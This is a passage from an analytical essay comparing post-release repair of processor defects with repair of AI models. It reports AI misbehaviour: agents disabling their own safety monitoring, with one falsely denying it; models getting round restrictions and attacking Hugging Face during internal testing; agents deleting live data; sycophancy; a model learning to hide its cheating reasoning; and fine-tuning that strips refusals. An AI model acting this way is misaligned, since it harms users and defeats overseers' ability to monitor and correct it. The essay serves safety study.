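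Sarangi and colleagues also suggested that a company with this circuit could skip the last ten weeks of testing, when engineers find almost no new bugs, and sell the chip earlier. These chip designers were making a modest version of the argument that better repair justifies less testing, since they would cut only the least productive weeks. They didn't try it, and their percentages count every bug equally. A company deciding whether to skip those weeks would need to know whether it could repair a bug serious enough to cause a recall.

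*Shielding Against Design Flaws with Field Repairable Control Logic* (Wagner, Bertacco and Austin, 2006) examines 37 bugs that had escaped testing in several makers' processors. Only two were in microcode, while 19 were in the control logic, which coordinates the chip's parts. Many of those 19 weren't tied to a particular instruction that a patch could replace. For example, one Intel processor missed a memory violation when two unrelated events happened in the same clock cycle.

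Their solution made the processor detect the states in which a bug could occur and run the next instruction in a slow, simple mode, which they had mathematically proved to work correctly. In tests with bugs they had planted, the processor lost little speed unless it had to switch modes more than about once in 100 clock cycles. An AI developer could similarly send risky requests to an older model that it understands better, but nobody can prove that the older model will answer them safely.

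These results come from simulations and from researchers' readings of defect lists, not from chips that customers used. They suggest that makers can expand the range of defects they can repair.

### Reading an errata sheet

In 1995, Intel published a list of 21 errata, or known defects, in the Pentium, including the division bug. Such lists are now routine. AMD (2025) defines an erratum as a deviation from the product's specification, and its list for the EPYC 9005 series of server processors contains 45 errata. AMD added 19 of them in the six months after it first published the list.

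One of the stranger entries is erratum 1474, which AMD (2023) published for an earlier series. The whole entry fits on half a page.

| Part of the entry | What AMD wrote, in plain terms |
|---|---|
| Description | A core (one of the chip's processing units) fails to wake from a deep sleep state about 1,044 days after the last restart |
| Potential effect | The core hangs |
| Suggested workaround | Restart the computer before then, or disable the sleep state |
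| Fix planned | None |

No laboratory runs a chip for almost three years before it goes on sale, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find this bug. The bug is also mild, since most owners, as ServeTheHome points out, restart their machines sooner than that for security updates. But an owner who didn't know about it could have struggled to find the cause of a failure, because a computer running Linux may show no obvious symptoms, according to Dell's *PowerEdge* support notice.

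AMD never planned to fix the bug, but publishing it made it easy to avoid and let other companies build the workaround into their products. The developers of Xen, software that runs several virtual computers on one machine, programmed Xen to set a timer and disable the sleep state before the failure was due. Pau Monne (2023) later updated this code because AMD had found that the bug affected more of its processors than it had first listed.

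The project *RemembERR* collected every public erratum for Intel Core processors and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. Removing duplicates left 1,128 errata, 743 from Intel and 385 from AMD. Two people classified each one independently, then settled their disagreements.

The study found that 49 percent of the errata required at least two different kinds of trigger, such as a change of settings together with a change of power state. A test that tries one condition at a time would miss these. Some bugs remained through 11 generations of processors.

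Intel suggested no workaround for 35.9 percent of its errata, and AMD suggested none for 28.1 percent. Many errata concern things like inaccurate performance counters, which engineers use to measure a program's speed, and may not be worth working around, so the lack of a workaround doesn't mean that a bug is dangerous and beyond repair. Still, chipmakers clearly don't repair every defect they find, and often they only tell customers about it.

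### How developers repair a model

AI developers have more ways to change a product after release than chipmakers do. The main ones are in the table below.

| Repair | What the developer changes | Nearest equivalent for a chip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The system prompt, a standing text that the model reads before each conversation | A workaround in software | The model may not follow them |
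| A filter | A separate program that blocks certain requests or answers | Switching off a feature | It also blocks some harmless uses |
| Retraining | The model's parameters | A respin | It can change other behaviour |
| Rollback | Which version people use | None for the circuits | It needs an earlier version without the fault |

When the model runs on the developer's own servers, any of these repairs can reach every user at once, but a microcode patch may have to pass through several companies before it reaches users.

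New instructions and filters don't change the model itself, just as a microcode patch doesn't remove the bug from the chip's permanent memory. The original behaviour can return if someone removes the filter or finds a way round it. Retraining can change the behaviour itself, but it takes longer. Rolling back to an earlier version is often the quickest way to remove a fault that an update introduced, but it doesn't help if every earlier version has the same fault.

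### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used two of these repairs within days in April 2025, after an update made its model GPT-4o excessively eager to please, which researchers call *sycophancy*. The company released the update in ChatGPT on April 25. The new version flattered people. More worryingly, it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's description, which lennxa reproduces in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

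OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. It later wrote that the automated evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, where a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one, the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

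OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company had good test results and only a vague unease to weigh against them, so it released the model. It later said this was "the wrong call", as quoted in FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025).

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version (company timeline quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday and that paying users were due to get it later that day. The whole episode lasted about four days, whereas Intel took almost two months from Nicely's first report just to offer everyone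 a new chip.

Four days is still a long time for a product with 500 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives for ChatGPT. If someone stopped taking a medicine or left a job that weekend because of the model's answers, restoring the old version on Tuesday didn't reverse that decision.

The A/B test was effectively a small rollout stage, and its result was misleading. OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, so a larger or longer test of the same kind might have made the company even more confident. Complaints exposed the flattery after the general release because it was blatant, but a subtler version could have lasted much longer.

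Sycophancy was common enough for people to notice within a weekend, and OpenAI already knew it was a risk. A test with a few hundred conversations would probably have detected it before release. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and, although the rollback had succeeded, added more testing before release, including sycophancy evaluations. According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, it also decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, and it introduced an "alpha" phase of testing by users.

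### Why a repair can change other behaviour

OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o unintentionally made the model flatter people. The update combined several changes to how training rewarded the model's answers, including a new signal based on user feedback. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which OpenAI believes had been limiting sycophancy.

Side effects like this are hard to avoid because each of a model's parameters contributes to many kinds of answer. Changing parameters to improve one kind can alter others that the developer wasn't checking. A microcode patch, by contrast, takes effect only at the addresses in its match registers.

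In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme example. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In about 20 percent of its answers, it made claims such as that AI should enslave humans, which the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something general about how to treat people, not just how to write bad code.

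A respin of a chip can introduce new bugs too, but a chip designer can usually tell which circuits a change affects. An AI developer can't yet reliably tell which behaviors retraining affects, so it needs to repeat all its tests afterward, including those that seem unrelated to the repair.

### Repairing the symptom or the cause

Some critics think that repeated repairs make AI models look safer than they are. Zvi Mowshowitz argued this on his blog, thezvi, about OpenAI's long-running model, which had repeatedly got round restrictions during internal use. He praised OpenAI for pausing access and publishing what had happened, but wrote that patching each new incident in the way it had amounts to "sitting on a time bomb". He thought most of the repairs would help the company catch the model's attempts to get round restrictions without removing its motive for making them. He also doubted that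 the model had misbehaved because it forgot its instructions, one of the problems OpenAI trained it to overcome.

This is a bigger concern for models than for chips. When a monitor blocks one way around a restriction, a model that keeps trying to finish a task may look for another, as OpenAI's model did. A processor doesn't respond this way when AMD disables a sleep state that can make it hang.

A repair can also teach a model to hide the problem. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, penalised a model when its written reasoning showed that it planned to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it, so anyone counting suspicious reasoning would have thought the repair had worked.

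However, retraining can sometimes correct much more than the behavior shown in its examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a model that had become hostile after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. A few hundred secure examples were enough to restore normal answers to questions unrelated to code, which the insecure code had also affected.

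That is encouraging, but the researchers had created the fault themselves shortly before and knew what had caused it. A developer repairing a released model usually doesn't know the cause. The training that reduced covert rule-breaking in OpenAI's o3 is closer to a real repair, though some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests.

Mowshowitz's objection is therefore right about some repairs and not others. A developer can partly check which kind it has made by keeping some situations out of the retraining and seeing whether the model behaves better in those too. OpenAI's check on its long-running model used only situations in which the model had already misbehaved, so it didn't show that the model had become less inclined to try bad actions, or that the new safeguards would catch a new trick.

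### What makers tell the public

The accounts that AMD and OpenAI gave of their defects are useful for different things.

| | AMD's erratum 1474 | OpenAI on the GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | A named series, later extended | The update of April 25 |
| Trigger | About 1,044 days without a restart | No precise trigger |
| Effect | A core hangs | Flattery, and encouragement of anger and impulsive acts |
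| Workaround for customers | Restart, or disable a sleep state | None; OpenAI changed the system prompt itself |
| Permanent repair | None planned | Rollback |
| Cause | Not given | Several changes to training |
| Why testing missed it | Not given | No test for sycophancy, and too little weight on testers' doubts |

OpenAI's account is better for learning from the mistake, but AMD's is more useful to someone who has to keep a server running. AMD's is also numbered, follows a standard layout and appears in a list, so a customer can look up every known defect in a particular product.

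AI developers would struggle to write entries this exact. An erratum is a departure from a specification, and a model has no complete specification of what it should do. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out rules, but people can disagree about whether an answer breaks them. A model may also fail on only some attempts at the same request, so a useful entry would have to give a failure rate and the conditions under which the developer measured it. A developer could still list which versions have a known problem, what tends to trigger it, and whether it plans a fix.

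OpenAI has begun to publish more of its failures. By mid-October 2026, it had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The count includes only what the company found and chose to publish, so it can't be used to compare OpenAI's safety with that of a company that publishes less. Counts of chip errata have the same limitation. A 1995 editorial in Microprocessor Report said that every processor has flaws and that makers should publish them as quickly as possible, starting with the severe ones.

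Governments now require some reports by law.

| Law | Applies from | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" |

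These laws give regulators information but don't create anything like a public errata sheet. Under SB 53, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. It doesn't have to include a workaround or a list of affected versions. The report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

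SB 53 also sets a high threshold for reporting. Its critical safety incidents mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, although they include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The GPT-4o update and the Medicare breach probably wouldn't have qualified. Even if the breach had qualified, the Australian agency wouldn't have learned about the security flaw in its website from a report to California.

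The European reporting duty is closer to an erratum because it covers corrective measures as well as the incident, but those reports also go to regulators. A business that builds on a model therefore still depends on the developer's announcements to learn what is wrong with the version it uses.

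## Failures that cannot be fixed after release

A company that says it has fixed a fault may mean any of three things:

1. *Future copies are sound.* The company has corrected the design, so the products it makes from now on won't have the fault.
2. *Copies already in use are sound.* The correction has reached the products that customers have.
3. *The harm is undone.* Everyone is as well off as if the fault had never occurred.

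Intel corrected the division table in new Pentiums and replaced the chips of owners who asked, but it couldn't correct the wrong answers that faulty Pentiums had already given.

An AI developer that runs a model only on its own servers gets the first two together, which makes AI models look much easier to repair than chips. But a developer can't replace copies it doesn't control, and even a quick replacement doesn't undo what the old model did. A repair can also fail because the system that delivers it is faulty, or because users don't want it.

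### Products the maker can't reach

The first instructions a processor runs are usually in read-only memory (ROM), a permanent part of the chip. Everything that loads later depends on this code, so makers want it to be permanent to keep attackers from rewriting it, but that means the makers can't rewrite it either.

Intel (2020) documents a fault of this kind in its chipsets, the chips that connect a processor to the rest of the computer. Each chipset contains a small separate computer that checks and loads the firmware (built-in software) of other components. A protective circuit controls which components can write to this small computer's memory, but it stays off for several hundred microseconds after the small computer starts, until the ROM code turns it on. During this time, an attacker who already controls another component can take over the small computer.

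In newer chipsets, Intel made the protection active from the start. The ROM in older chipsets "does not have any patching mechanism", so Intel could only work around the fault. On one family of chipsets, for example, updated firmware blocks the other components just before the small computer resets, and unblocks them once the protection is on. An attacker with physical access to the machine might bypass this by reinstalling the old firmware. Some chipsets can prevent older firmware from running, but four of the eight families that Intel lists can't.

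Positive Technologies, the security company that found the fault, reports in *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* that most Intel chipsets of the previous five years had it. Intel points out that Positive Technologies demonstrated its attack on a computer whose maker hadn't applied the settings that normally lock a computer before sale.

CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, describes a flaw in the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips that no firmware update can patch. Later chips didn't have this flaw, but in June 2026 researchers disclosed a different boot-memory flaw in the A12 and A13, according to TechRepublic's *New Apple Exploit Exposes Millions of iPhones Worldwide, No Software Fix Available* (2026). An attacker needs physical access to the phone, which limits the harm considerably, but millions of owners can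 remove the flaw only by buying another phone.

A developer also cannot fix the copies of an open-weight AI model that other people have downloaded, though for a different reason. The parameters are easy to change, but only the person who has the copy can change them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with two open-weight models, acknowledges that attackers could retrain them to cause harm and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. The company can release a better model later, but nobody has to switch to it.

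Suppose a model gives someone dangerous help once in every 10 million uses, and people use it a million times a day. It will fail about once every ten days. If the developer runs the model itself and repairs it after a month, the model will fail about three times before the repair. If people keep using downloaded copies at the same rate for three years, those copies will fail about 110 times.

A developer also cannot fix a stolen model, and may not know that anyone has it. The thief may have taken a version that the developer never intended to release and that lacks the public product's safeguards. This is one reason METR wants developers to test models before using them widely inside the company.

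A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still repair it, but other developers may soon publish a similar one. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, governments can still use export controls to reduce the danger, but only at certain chokepoints.

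### How OpenAI tested a model it couldn't take back

Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Other developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker can retrain the released version. They therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method they call *malicious fine-tuning*.

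The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it remained about as capable as before. So the refusals OpenAI had trained into the model offered little protection against someone able to retrain it.

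For biology, the team then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer expert questions. OpenAI had found that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, so the team had another model insert errors into real instructions and trained the original model to find them. For hacking, the team gave the model a terminal and 264 puzzles from security competitions, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

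The biology training helped a lot, partly because it stopped the model from refusing. The model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. The hacking training made little difference. On professional-level puzzles the improvement was within the margin of error, and neither this model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team blamed general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early on promising approaches.

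OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. It concluded that the retrained model was below that level too. The retrained model was generally somewhat better at biology than other open-weight models, but on most tests at least one of those models already scored close to the version OpenAI planned to release.

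The team had reason to be cautious about these results, because its training data covered only some of the relevant skills, its tools were simple, and a real attacker might do better. On the other hand, it didn't retrain the competing models in the same way, so it probably underestimated how dangerous those already were. People will also keep inventing better ways to train and use models, which no test in 2025 could have accounted for, and they can apply them to copies of gpt-oss that they downloaded years earlier.

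OpenAI had also tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data and roughly halving the amount it used from several biology datasets. The team found that the model knew about as much biology as they would have expected without the halving.

Wallace and colleagues write that because OpenAI could do little after release, it gave more weight than usual to how much the model would add to what attackers already had. This is fairly direct evidence that a developer needs to know more before release when it can't make repairs afterwards. It doesn't show that OpenAI was especially strict, though, because comparing a model with others already available can make a release easier to justify. The team warns that a series of developers could each add a little until open-weight models were very dangerous, and says that developers should also consider the absolute risk.

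Thinking Machines Lab, which released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026, tested it internally and studied worst-case fine-tuning. It also gave early access to four outside organisations, which looked for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, dangerous chemical, biological and hacking abilities, and attempts by the model to escape control. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that Inkling probably didn't add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, but says that this finding isn't sufficient by itself. The company also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

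For more capable models, the company suggests giving access in stages, starting with monitored use on its own servers or access for vetted defenders, and publishing the weights only when the evidence supports it. The developer can still withdraw the model until then, so monitoring real use is very useful for an open-weight model if the developer does it before the weights are public.

### Damage that has already happened

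Intel's Raptor Lake processors, first sold in 2022, damaged themselves in use. The microcode sometimes requested too much voltage, which over time wore out a clock-distribution circuit in the processor's cores. Shilov, in *Intel finds root cause of CPU crashing and instability errors*, lists four conditions that led to the damage, and Intel dealt with them one at a time.

| Date | Change | Problem |
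|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Recommended power settings | Some motherboards exceeded Intel's power guidelines |
| June 2024 | Microcode 0x125 | Some processors kept running at high speed when too hot |
| August 2024 | Microcode 0x129 | The processor requested high voltages for long periods |
| September 2024 | Microcode 0x12B | The processor requested high voltages when idle or doing light work |
| 2025 | Microcode 0x12F | Intel had more reports from computers left running for days with little to do |

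A damaged processor needs a higher minimum voltage to work reliably. When it doesn't get that voltage, programs crash or the computer freezes. Intel said the damage could build up over many episodes of high voltage. Its August patch limited voltage requests to 1.55 volts, which Intel described as a preventive measure for processors without symptoms.

None of the patches could restore a damaged chip, because microcode controls how much voltage the processor requests and can't rebuild a worn circuit. Intel could perhaps have kept some damaged chips running longer by giving them more voltage, but high voltage had damaged them in the first place. Intel could change the faulty code after sale, but the bug had already damaged chips by the time it did.

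Intel took a long time to find the cause. Puget Systems, which builds workstations, thinks this was understandable because motherboard settings were a reasonable first suspect. Many motherboards had shipped with the processor's protections turned off and a power limit of 4,096 watts, which is effectively no limit. Puget Systems had used stricter settings, and its failure rate was lower than the 50 percent some users reported, but still above average and rising.

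The patches also slowed users' machines only slightly, by about 2 percent on average and about 5 percent in the worst case, according to Puget Systems' measurements. If Intel had found the bug in its laboratory, it could have prevented the damage with almost no loss of performance. Even the last patch, 0x12F, depends on motherboard makers to distribute it. When Intel announced it on its community forum, an owner immediately asked what to do if the motherboard's manufacturer never released it.

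Intel told owners of damaged processors to have them replaced, and added two years to its usual three-year warranty on processors sold in retail boxes. A replacement gives the owner a working processor, but it doesn't recover the work they lost in crashes. Some owners did not claim one, and Firefox crash reports from the July 2025 heat waves suggest that many faulty Raptor Lake processors were still in use a year after the first patches.

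AI agents can do lasting damage quickly. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault") that an agent using Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test version and wiped it. Backups restored only some of the data. Retraining the model might prevent the same mistake, but it wouldn't recover the lost data.

In October 2026, the Swedish edition of the television competition *The Challenge* lost its finished season a few weeks before broadcast. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites newspaper sources who said an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The backup system had also failed, but the raw footage survived. The editors could start again, though they had lost months of work. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed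 "the human factor" instead of AI.

TV4 may be right, since somebody gave the agent permission to delete files and somebody was responsible for the backups. Similarly, motherboard makers were responsible for removing Intel's power limits. That responsibility affects who should pay, but not whether the model's developer can undo the loss. In both deletion cases, recovery depended on whether the customer had kept copies.

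Models can also cause damage before release, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. According to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible.

The most serious alleged harm is injury to users. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It has since introduced parental controls, which may protect other teenagers, but if the parents' account is right, neither those controls nor any change to the model can undo the harm to their family.

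### Information that has got out

Intel generates a random master key for each chipset and stores it permanently in the chip's fuses at the factory. The chipset derives other keys from it, including those that protect stored data. An attacker who exploited the boot-memory fault could copy the master key and then decrypt that data. Positive Technologies adds that the owner would have no way to detect the theft.

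New firmware can make the theft harder, but it can't change the master key in the fuses. If someone steals the separate key that a chipset uses to prove its identity, the chipset can request a new one from Intel's servers. But it protects that request with a key derived from the master key, so a thief who had the master key could presumably get the replacement too. Intel lists a case with "no recovery", in which film companies would no longer trust the chipset to protect their videos and its owner might have to watch them at lower resolution.

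AI models can disclose secrets from their training data. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it recite text it had memorised, including a real person's contact details. OpenAI could block the trick, but it couldn't take the text back from anyone who had already obtained it. It also couldn't take back the code that its long-running model posted on GitHub, because other entrants had copied it before the company closed the submission.

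Some leaks can be remedied after release. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics site retrieved some credentials, which the site's owner can make useless by issuing new ones. But the owner can't make someone forget a file they have read, and people can't change their medical histories if those leak. A developer deciding how much to test for leaks should therefore ask whether anyone could make the leaked information useless afterwards.

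Dangerous knowledge is the hardest case because nobody can take it back. If a model teaches someone how to make a pathogen more dangerous, its developer can close the account and retrain the model, but the person will still know how. The harm the model has done depends partly on whether that person could have learned the same thing elsewhere. A developer may overestimate the danger of an answer that is already in textbooks, but it may also underestimate the danger of a model that finds the relevant public facts, fits them together and corrects the user's mistakes.

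### A faulty repair channel

A processor should accept a microcode patch only if the patch came from the processor's maker. In outline, AMD ensures this by computing a short fingerprint of each patch and signing the fingerprint. The processor then computes the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature. This works only if nobody can make a different patch with the same fingerprint.

Researchers at Google discovered that people could do this and named the flaw EntrySign. AMD had computed its fingerprints with a function called CMAC, according to Google's explanation on the security mailing list Openwall (2025). CMAC is secure only while its key is secret, but TechSpot reports that AMD had used an example key printed in a public NIST document. Anyone who recognised the key could create malicious microcode that an AMD processor would accept.

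An attacker needs administrator rights to exploit the flaw, and someone with those rights can already do a lot of damage. The flaw matters most in cloud data centres, where AMD sells a feature that is meant to protect a customer's virtual machine even from the company that runs the hardware. AMD warned that malicious microcode could defeat this protection.

AMD had to use its patch mechanism to repair a flaw in that same mechanism. AMD sent computer makers corrected start-up code for most of the affected server processors in December 2024, before it disclosed the flaw in February 2025. In April it added its newest generation, Zen 5, to the list of affected products. Customers who rent a virtual computer can request a signed report from the processor to check that the fix is installed.

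Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a guide for users of that version of Linux, explains why the owner has to update the computer's BIOS. The faulty check happens early in start-up, so an operating system update comes too late to fix it completely. AMD also had to change its signature format, and a computer with an old BIOS can't verify the new one. On such a computer, an older version of Linux that tries to load a new patch may cause an error or return the processor to the outdated microcode stored in the BIOS.

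To prevent this, AMD arranged for updated versions of Linux to recognise an old BIOS and load the last compatible microcode, from October 2025. This keeps the earlier repairs, but the computer can't receive later ones from the operating system until its owner updates the BIOS. In April 2026, sixteen months after AMD sent out the first corrections, Ubuntu had made the necessary changes in its newest release and was still working on older releases.

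Testing whether genuine patches load correctly wouldn't have exposed EntrySign, because they loaded correctly. AMD would have needed someone to try to forge a patch, or to read the design and recognise the key. Repair channels can also fail without an attacker. In 1982, a faulty update cut off NASA's contact with its Viking 1 lander on Mars.

AI developers rely on monitoring to find faults that need repair, so if the monitoring itself fails, any later fault can go unrepaired. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while doing routine work, and one agent then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents had interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying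 explanation.

A processor with the EntrySign flaw is dangerous only if a person forges a patch for it, but OpenAI's agents weakened the system meant to monitor them without anyone attacking the company. As far as OpenAI reported, the agents weren't trying to hide anything else. OpenAI is making its monitoring harder for models to disable and developing evaluations for this behaviour. It will need these before it can rely much on the monitoring when it finds no problems.

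### Repairs that users resist

Customers sometimes prefer to keep a fault even when the maker has a working fix and a reliable way to deliver it. The best-known case in chips is Spectre, a group of security flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018.

Modern processors predict which instructions a program will need next and run them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache. Spectre attacks cause wrong predictions that make the processor access secret data, then work out the data from those traces. Chipmakers couldn't simply turn prediction off, because processors get much of their speed from it. Microcode patches and operating system changes restrict it in certain situations, which slows programs down.

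The size of the slowdown depends on the program. In November 2018, Linux developers turned on one of the protections for all programs, and some programs on Intel processors lost up to half their speed. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, questioned whether a protection that slowed programs so much should be on by default. The developers then restricted it mainly to programs that requested it. They later added a single setting that turns off most protections of this kind.

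Using that setting can be reasonable. A Spectre attack requires the attacker's code to run on the same processor as the secret, so the risk is low for a laboratory computer that runs only the laboratory's own programs and much higher for a cloud company that rents one machine to several strangers. But some owners will misjudge their risk, and the processor maker can't force them to accept the repair.

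An AI developer can force users to accept a new model, at least technically. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others compared losing it to losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and it soon made GPT-5's manner warmer. It didn't retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

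OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o as part of a product launch, not to repair a specific fault, and it had already undone the worst of the model's flattery in April. Still, it advertised GPT-5 as less sycophantic, and a model's eagerness to please may be part of why people become attached to it. A fault that users like is therefore harder to remove the longer they have had it. OpenAI had complete control over which model ran on its servers, but customers still persuaded it to reverse the withdrawal.

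### What to test before release

The five kinds of failure leave different things unfixed, and a developer can prepare for them in different ways.

| Kind of failure | Chip case | AI case | What may remain unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product is out of reach | Faults in boot memory | Open-weight and stolen models | Copies in use |
| Damage has already happened | Raptor Lake | Deleted data, alleged injuries | The harm; for Raptor Lake, also the damaged chips |
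| Information has got out | Keys fixed in hardware | Private data, dangerous knowledge | The harm; for keys, also copies in use |
| The repair channel is faulty | EntrySign | Agents weakening their monitoring | Copies in use, until someone repairs the channel |
| Users resist the repair | Spectre protections | GPT-4o | Copies in use |

If a developer can't fix a product after release, it has to test the most dangerous version that someone else could make from it, as well as the version it plans to publish. A chipmaker can reduce the problem by keeping permanent code as short as possible and checking it thoroughly. An AI developer can't reduce a model's parameters to a few lines that it understands, so it has more reason to delay publishing them.

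Because some damage is permanent, testers need to check for slow wear as well as immediate failure. Chipmakers can speed up wear by running chips hot and at high voltage, but Raptor Lake shows that they also need to test idle processors, even though idling isn't expected to cause much stress. For AI agents, testers can set up a disposable database, give the agent an ambiguous instruction and see whether it asks before deleting anything. Customers can limit the harm from a mistaken deletion by keeping backups and not giving the agent access to live data.

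Random testing has a severe limit when even one failure is unacceptable. To expect less than one failure in *N* uses, a developer needs a failure rate below 1/*N*. After *n* clean tests, the rule of three excludes only rates above about 3/*n*, so

3/*n* < 1/*N*, and therefore *n* > 3*N*

The developer would need more than three failure-free tests for every time people will ever use the model. For a billion uses, that is more than three billion tests, all as realistic as actual use. No developer can do this, so the developer has to search deliberately for the failure, as Wallace and colleagues did, or prevent the model from taking the irreversible action, for instance by requiring a person's approval.

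The repair channel needs to be tested before anyone depends on it. A chipmaker can hire people to try to forge patches. An AI developer can rehearse a rollback, and can give an agent a task that would be easier with the monitor turned off to see whether the agent tries to turn it off. These tests take much less work than testing everything the model might do, and a developer that wants to rely on later repair has the most reason to run them.

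Testing helps least with repairs that users resist. A company can measure how much a security patch slows a chip, but it can't learn in a few weeks of testing how attached millions of people will become to a model over a year. It can look for traits likely to cause attachment, such as sycophancy, and decide whether to release the model with them.

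## The argument for relying on repair, premise by premise

A developer that wants to rely on repair instead of testing has to believe four things:

1. Minor failures come before serious ones of the same kind.
2. Someone notices the minor failures.
3. The repair arrives before the harm grows large.
4. People can tolerate the harm that happens anyway.

The argument holds for a kind of failure only if all four premises are true of it. The developer then loses little by letting real use reveal the failure. A developer could therefore be right to rely on repair when a chatbot's tone is odd but wrong to rely on it when the chatbot helps users with weapons.

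### What advocates of learning from use claim

OpenAI is probably the best-known advocate of learning from use. It initially held back GPT-2 because it worried about malicious uses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company then expected AI to change the world in one sudden jump, so all it could do was practise caution on weaker systems. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks developers can make the next one safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI calls this *iterative deployment* and writes that, if AI develops this way, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

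The company says in the same document that it assesses models both before and after deployment. In July 2026 it still called pre-release evaluations "essential", after its long-running model's behaviour had shown what they could miss. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thinks the document subtly tips the company towards releasing a model unless it has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company with that leaning could run every test and still release too readily, because it would treat an unclear result as permission to go ahead.

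Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Sam Bowman, goes further in accepting that developers will make mistakes. Bowman doubts that researchers will soon understand AI well enough to predict whether an attempt to align a model (give it the goals its developers intend) will succeed. He therefore wants developers to build about half a dozen largely independent ways of catching a misaligned model, like the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. When one gives a warning, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds part of the training and tries again. But he relies mainly on audits during training, with monitoring after deployment as a secondary check.

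Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, argues that detection is more important than prevention, but in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he also calls for significant work on safety infrastructure before and after deployment.

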